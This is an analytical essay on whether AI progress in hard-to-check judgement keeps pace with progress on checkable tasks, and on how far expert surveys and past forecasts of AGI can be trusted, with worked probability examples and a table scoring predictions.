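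Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret what they saw. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 had reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI and described the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". The public figures also rely heavily on a capabilities index built from benchmarks, so they measure progress mostly on tasks with clear scores.

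A doubling is roughly what one would expect if AI sped up only the engineering. Suppose a share j of research time goes on judgement, which stays at human speed, and AI makes the rest s times faster. Then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (j + (1 − j)/s)

| Share of time spent on judgement | Speed-up if the rest is five times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.8 | 5 |
| 40% | 1.9 | 2.5 |
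| 60% | 1.5 | 1.7 |

With judgement at 40% of the work, even infinitely fast engineering can't speed up research by more than 2.5 times. The formula leaves out the time experiments spend running on computers, which would lower the limit, but AI might raise it by giving people better information and so speeding up their judgement. Still, a twofold speedup is weak evidence of transfer. A tenfold speedup would be much stronger evidence, because AI would also have to be doing most of the judging, unless judgement is less than a tenth of the work.

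The same limit matters for forecasts that research will keep accelerating. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. If judgement is a bottleneck, the acceleration will level off unless models get better at it.

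A smaller METR experiment has a cleaner design but tests only checkable work. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each person had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. Anyone can check a program's speed by timing it, so the experiment can't show whether the newer model would help as much in choosing what to build.

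### Why judgement might lag

If models are worse at judgement than at mathematics because their training lacks feedback on judgement, the next generation should improve at it mainly where developers have paid experts to grade answers or built a good automatic grader. Related tasks without a grader would fall further behind mathematics. Psychotherapy and private negotiations would be especially hard, because few transcripts exist for models to learn from.

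Another explanation is that models learn too slowly and stop learning after training. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, an essay from November 2025, argues that general intelligence requires learning quickly from little experience, and a large stock of fixed skills is no substitute. Its main example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which first learned from human games and then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. A person who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have practised for about 23 years, so AlphaStar had more than 2,500 times as much practice. The essay adds that human opponents can adapt to a program whose skills are fixed.

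The comparison shows how much experience AlphaStar needed in training, but models can also learn during a task from what they have just seen, as GPT-6 Astra did in the ARC-AGI-3 games. The essay's claim that language models had produced no correct new idea is also out of date. The essay's argument is stronger for jobs that last months or years, where people keep improving while a model has to rely on its notes.

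If weak learning is the cause, the next generation of models should do well early in a long project and fall behind people later. Giving models a way to learn continuously should narrow the gap, even without new graders. Kirgis and colleagues' agents, which hardly changed course after criticism, fit this explanation fairly well. The philosophical ratings don't fit it, because each one is a short, separate judgement that requires no learning on the job.

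The gap may also come partly from the graders. If they are biased against AI, models should score higher when graders don't know who wrote the work. Researchers could test this by giving human experts the same six days as the agents and mixing the papers together before grading. If graders are merely inconsistent, models' agreement with them should level off below 100% even if the models keep improving.

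### The trend that would count

Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, argues that sceptics confuse AI being worse at a task with AI improving slowly at it. Models have improved steadily for three years on Cooper and colleagues' dataset, and Todd extrapolates that they will match human experts in the first half of 2028. On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16% in November. Scores have also risen on a test of "research taste", which measures how little compute a model's experiments need to reach a given result. Todd concludes that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, but concedes that conceptual reasoning, research taste and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average.

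These trends are good evidence that progress isn't confined to mathematics and code. They are weaker evidence of transfer, because scores also rise when developers train on similar tasks with human graders, or when better pretraining gives a model more knowledge. The research-taste test has a numerical result, so software can mark it. More generally, we can track progress only on skills that someone has found a way to score, and developers can train for those scores. Progress on judgement that nobody has learned to measure is likely to be slower. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own finding that AI progress has sped up.

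The broad claim doesn't need transfer. Training with human graders would be enough if it worked in nearly every field, but it would be slow and expensive, and graders can reward only the improvements they can recognise. Transfer would avoid both problems. Researchers could measure transfer directly by giving copies of one model different amounts of reinforcement learning on mathematics and code alone, then testing each copy on philosophical arguments, legal advice and research plans. Scores that rose steadily with the amount of training would be strong evidence for transfer.

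Without such an experiment, the most useful trend to track is how far judgement lags behind skill at checkable tasks. Suppose models in December 2026 are as good at judgement as models were at checkable tasks two years earlier. If the lag stays at two years, models in December 2028 will be as good at judgement as the December 2026 models were at checkable tasks. If judgement improves only half as fast, the lag will have grown to three years by then. A steady or shrinking lag across several generations of models would support the broad claim, provided that developers had not trained on the tests and graders did not know which work came from AI.

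No published trend meets those conditions yet. The move from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" encourages supporters of scaling, but it covers only one kind of task over one year. The slow growth of OpenAI's internal time horizon, which Naam noted, suggests the opposite, though it could mean either that the lag is growing or that staff are giving better models harder work. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

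Suppose a reader thinks the broad claim and the checkable-fields view are equally likely, and that the improvement in judgement so far had a 90% chance of happening under the first and a 60% chance under the second. The reader's belief in the broad claim should then rise from 50% to 60%. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If the original authors began to accept the agents' papers, that would be stronger evidence, because no developer could have trained on the answers to unpublished questions.

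## Expert opinion and the record of past forecasts

Nobody has yet reliably measured whether AI's judgement is keeping up with its mathematics, so many people rely on the opinions of those who know the technology best. Expert opinion is good evidence if the experts have been right about similar questions before, judge independently of one another, and all understand the question in the same way. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts against the next day's weather hundreds of times a year, but no AI researcher has ever found out whether a forecast of superhuman general intelligence was right.

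Independence matters more than the number of experts. If the errors of n experts have an average correlation of ρ, averaging their opinions is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors of 475 experts have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, their average forecast is about as informative as that of 10 independent experts. The errors of people who read the same papers and use the same models could easily be that correlated.

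### The 76% who doubted scaling

Sceptics often cite a survey in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In the survey, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. Respondents chose which themes to answer questions on, and about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, while 31% answered the ones on AI in robots. If the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% is a percentage of about 150 to 260 people.

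It is also unclear whether respondents who answered "unlikely" were rejecting a narrow claim about large language models, a broader claim, or both. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the question as being about large language models, but its wording, "current AI approaches", is broader. By early 2025, that phrase could have included the first models trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length.

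Some of the reasons behind the 76% are now out of date. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the report listed weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory and causal reasoning. Models have since completed software tasks that take a person a week, though they still don't keep learning after release. Live Science reported that some respondents cited the fact that OpenAI hadn't released GPT-5, but OpenAI released it that August.

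The survey is still some evidence against the broad claim. Suppose there is an 80% chance that most researchers would doubt scaling if the claim is false, and a 60% chance if it is true. The second figure is high because experts often doubt things that turn out to work. The survey would then lower a 30% belief in the claim to 24%.

### Nearly the same question, 69 years apart

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and another estimated when machines would be able to do so for every occupation. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what companies would adopt.

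The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 for all tasks and by 2116 for all occupations. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why they differ so much. The respondents asked about occupations first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder.

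A smaller change in wording also mattered. Half the respondents named the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success, while the others gave the chance of success within fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For the question about all tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away in the first format and 34 years away in the second. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves, so the 2047 estimate combines two quite different results.

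Even a reliable forecast of when superhuman AI will arrive would not settle whether scaling is enough to produce it. A researcher who expects machines to do every task by 2047 may be assuming that someone will invent a new method by 2040.

### The newest panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), or LEAP, surveys experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records of predicting other events) every month. Repeated surveys let researchers check some answers against what happened.

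According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, LEAP asked about AGI in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median expected year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

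These answers imply only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, because they place half of an 80% chance by that date. The question is also about when a panel will agree, which could be years after the system exists.

An earlier LEAP question asked what percentage of the panel would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress by 2030. The institute reported the average answer for "rapid", 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. But a forecaster might be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and still think rapid progress almost impossible.

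### Forecasts that have come due

In August and September 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts when AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem or substantially help to solve one. They gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Williams reports that in September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

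The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event happens, a 10% forecast scores (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81 and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. One bad score proves little, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Some forecasters also gave low probabilities because the prize rules require at least a two-year wait after publication. But others argued that AI would need "entirely new architectures" to solve such a problem, and that argument has failed.

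Many of the more optimistic forecasters had relied on a statement that Demis Hassabis made in January 2025. He expected DeepMind, working with a team of mathematicians, to solve a Millennium problem within 12 to 18 months. The problem turned out to be Navier–Stokes, but a different company solved it, about two months after that period ended.

The panel also underestimated time horizons. In spring 2026 the median expert predicted that the longest time horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert expected the horizon to reach 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. If the horizon kept doubling every 131 days, the rate METR estimated, it would reach 8 hours by November 2026.

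The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* evaluates predictions that 169 superforecasters and domain experts made in 2022 about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. On the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%.

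Forecasters have not always underestimated progress. Grace and colleagues compared their results with a 2016 survey and found that researchers had moved 15 of the 18 shared milestones later and only 3 earlier. The recent underestimates are mostly about mathematics, programming and tests with definite answers, so they are a good reason to expect surprises in those fields but much weaker evidence about judgement.

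### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would fall between about 15 and 40 hours. At the time, the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra raised the estimate because growth seemed to have sped up.

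Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February. On 5 March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. Cotra also questioned whether such long horizons would mean much, because people can usually split a month of software work into smaller pieces. If AI agents can split work this way, a system that reliably handles 80-hour tasks might complete much larger projects.

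By November the reported horizon was about 40 hours. The January forecast was about 0.7 doublings too low, and the revised March guess was about 1.3 doublings too high. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its set of tasks and a few weeks of the year remained. But the March guess may have been less accurate than the January forecast because it relied heavily on one very uncertain estimate.

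### Predictions from both sides

The table gives scores for predictions by prominent advocates and critics of scaling. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that language models need explicit symbolic reasoning. *AI 2027* is a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025.

| Forecaster and date | Prediction | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Language models answered such questions correctly within about a year | Wrong |
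| Marcus, March 2024 | By the end of 2024, no GPT-5 or a disappointing one, and no robust solution to false statements by models | GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and models still made false statements | Right |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | In October 2025 Amodei called this true at Anthropic; it was not true of the whole industry | Depends on whose code |
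| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | The best models scored about 75% in August 2025 | Late |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 65% on OSWorld, a test of using a computer, by mid-2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61% at the end of September 2025 | Late |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | AI will speed up algorithmic progress at the leading company by 50% by early 2026 | METR estimated in October 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast at Anthropic | Plausibly on time |

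The last comparison is rough because METR measured capabilities, not algorithms, and its estimate was very uncertain. The scenario's main milestone, an AI system that outperforms the best human programmers, is set for March 2027, so nobody can check that forecast yet.

In 2023, LeCun also made a testable argument that small errors add up, as in the Tower of Hanoi. If each token has a one in 1,000 chance of leading the answer astray, and the model can't recover, an answer of 10,000 tokens is right about once in 22,000 attempts. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that the model can't recover is wrong. Models now often improve when they write more, which means they can notice and correct mistakes.

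Other well-known predictions are too vague to score. Marcus wrote in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", but gave no date or measure for testing the claim. Marcus's list of predictions for 2024 also included "no massive advance". That December, OpenAI's o3 scored much higher than earlier models on the ARC-AGI puzzles, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that was a massive advance. Amodei said in October 2024 that powerful AI could arrive "as early as 2026", which is consistent with almost any outcome because it allows for a later arrival.

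### How "scaling alone" protects both sides

In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". They argued that scaling laws predict a model's loss, not its new abilities, and that developers were running short of good text. They thought practice without human examples would work in a few areas, possibly including programming, but would be the exception. That forecast has fit events fairly well so far. But they set no date for their main prediction and did not define "scaling alone", so no result so far can refute it.

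If years of training with proof checkers produced a superhuman system, Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that scaling alone had not produced it, while supporters of scaling could say that developers had simply used more compute on a language model.

Both sides of the debate over scaling can already claim the same results as evidence. In 2025 Marcus argued that OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 had vindicated symbolic AI, because they did better when they could run code. Someone who believes in scaling would count those results as a success for large language models. AAAI's survey is open to interpretation in a similar way. About 62% of those who answered thought that symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning, but a language model that writes proofs for Lean could count as half symbolic or as hardly symbolic.

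If both sides can claim the same success, its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A forecaster can avoid this by listing in advance which methods the claim covers. For the broad claim, the list could include pretraining, reinforcement learning, search and tools, but exclude models whose parameters keep changing after release and separately trained models of the physical world. A superhuman system that needed either of the excluded methods would then count against the claim.

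Marcus's bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, is closer to this standard. They listed ten tasks in December 2024, and Brundage wins if AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours, turning written mathematical proofs into formal ones, and writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize. The bet doesn't restrict the methods, though, so a win for Brundage would show rapid progress but not that scaling caused it.

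### Financial interest and the missing track record

The heads of AI companies know results that outsiders don't, but they also need to attract investors. Suppose a chief executive has a 90% chance of predicting AGI within a few years if the broad claim is true, and a 70% chance if it is false. Someone who thought the claim was 30% likely should then raise that estimate only to about 36% after hearing the prediction. Outside investment is better evidence because investors lose money if they are wrong, though they may expect good returns from systems far below superhuman level.

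Sceptics have interests too. LeCun runs a company that is building an alternative to language models. University researchers, who made up most of AAAI's respondents, can't afford the largest training runs and would benefit if progress depended on new ideas. Statements against a person's interest therefore deserve more weight, though having an interest doesn't make an argument wrong. Examples of such statements are Cotra's public admission of error and Kokotajlo's revision of his AGI forecast from about 2027 to about 2030.

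A track record would normally show whose judgement to trust, even among forecasters with an interest in the outcome. In RAND's review, Sarma and colleagues find that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts from which to build one. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions of AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from past forecasts that had failed. Someone who predicts next year's benchmark scores well may still be poor at predicting general intelligence. Nobody knows whether expertise in AI or skill at forecasting matters more.

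Sarma and colleagues put little trust in specific forecast dates but consider the general shift towards earlier ones a strong signal, because surveys, prediction markets and models based on compute all show it. But these methods are less independent than they look, since forecasters read one another's work and react to the same product launches. The shift is also evidence that earlier forecasts were wrong. Forecasters who expect next year's news to move their dates earlier should move them now.

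Forecasts can also influence the outcome. Gordon Moore's prediction of how fast the number of components on a chip would grow became a target for the industry, which helped it come true. Confident forecasts about AI similarly attract money for larger training runs. A forecast of fast progress can therefore be right partly because people believed it, but belief won't make scaling sufficient if the method has a basic limit.

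### Forecasts still open

In October 2026, *The Free Press Journal* reported in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years and was "updating nearer and nearer". By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has estimated a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, so his short timeline is not a prediction that scaling is enough.

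Shane Legg, another co-founder of DeepMind, has a longer record. In 2011 his forecast for human-level AI had a mean of 2028, based largely on the growth of computing power. In November 2026, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, he gave a provisional 65% chance to a weaker milestone, a system that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. Legg has hardly changed his date in 15 years, while most experts have moved theirs much earlier. His consistency is impressive, but he is only one forecaster, and people notice him partly because his date now looks plausible.

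Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, relies heavily on time horizons and on the idea that AI will speed up its own development. METR's findings at Anthropic support the idea of a speed-up. Naam's comparison with AI companies' internal figures challenges the reliance on time horizons, because it suggests that the tasks models can handle are much shorter in real research than on METR's test. The two sides could make their disagreement testable by forecasting the internal 80% time horizon at the end of 2027. If it is still measured in minutes while METR's figure has reached months, Naam is right that the test exaggerates progress.

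Legg's forecast, Marcus's bet and Amodei's January 2026 prediction of models at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields can all be checked by the end of January 2028. The median expert on the LEAP panel doesn't expect AGI until around 2050. Both Legg and the panel could be right, because Legg's standard of matching what people typically can do is much lower than the panel's standard of beating a 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation.
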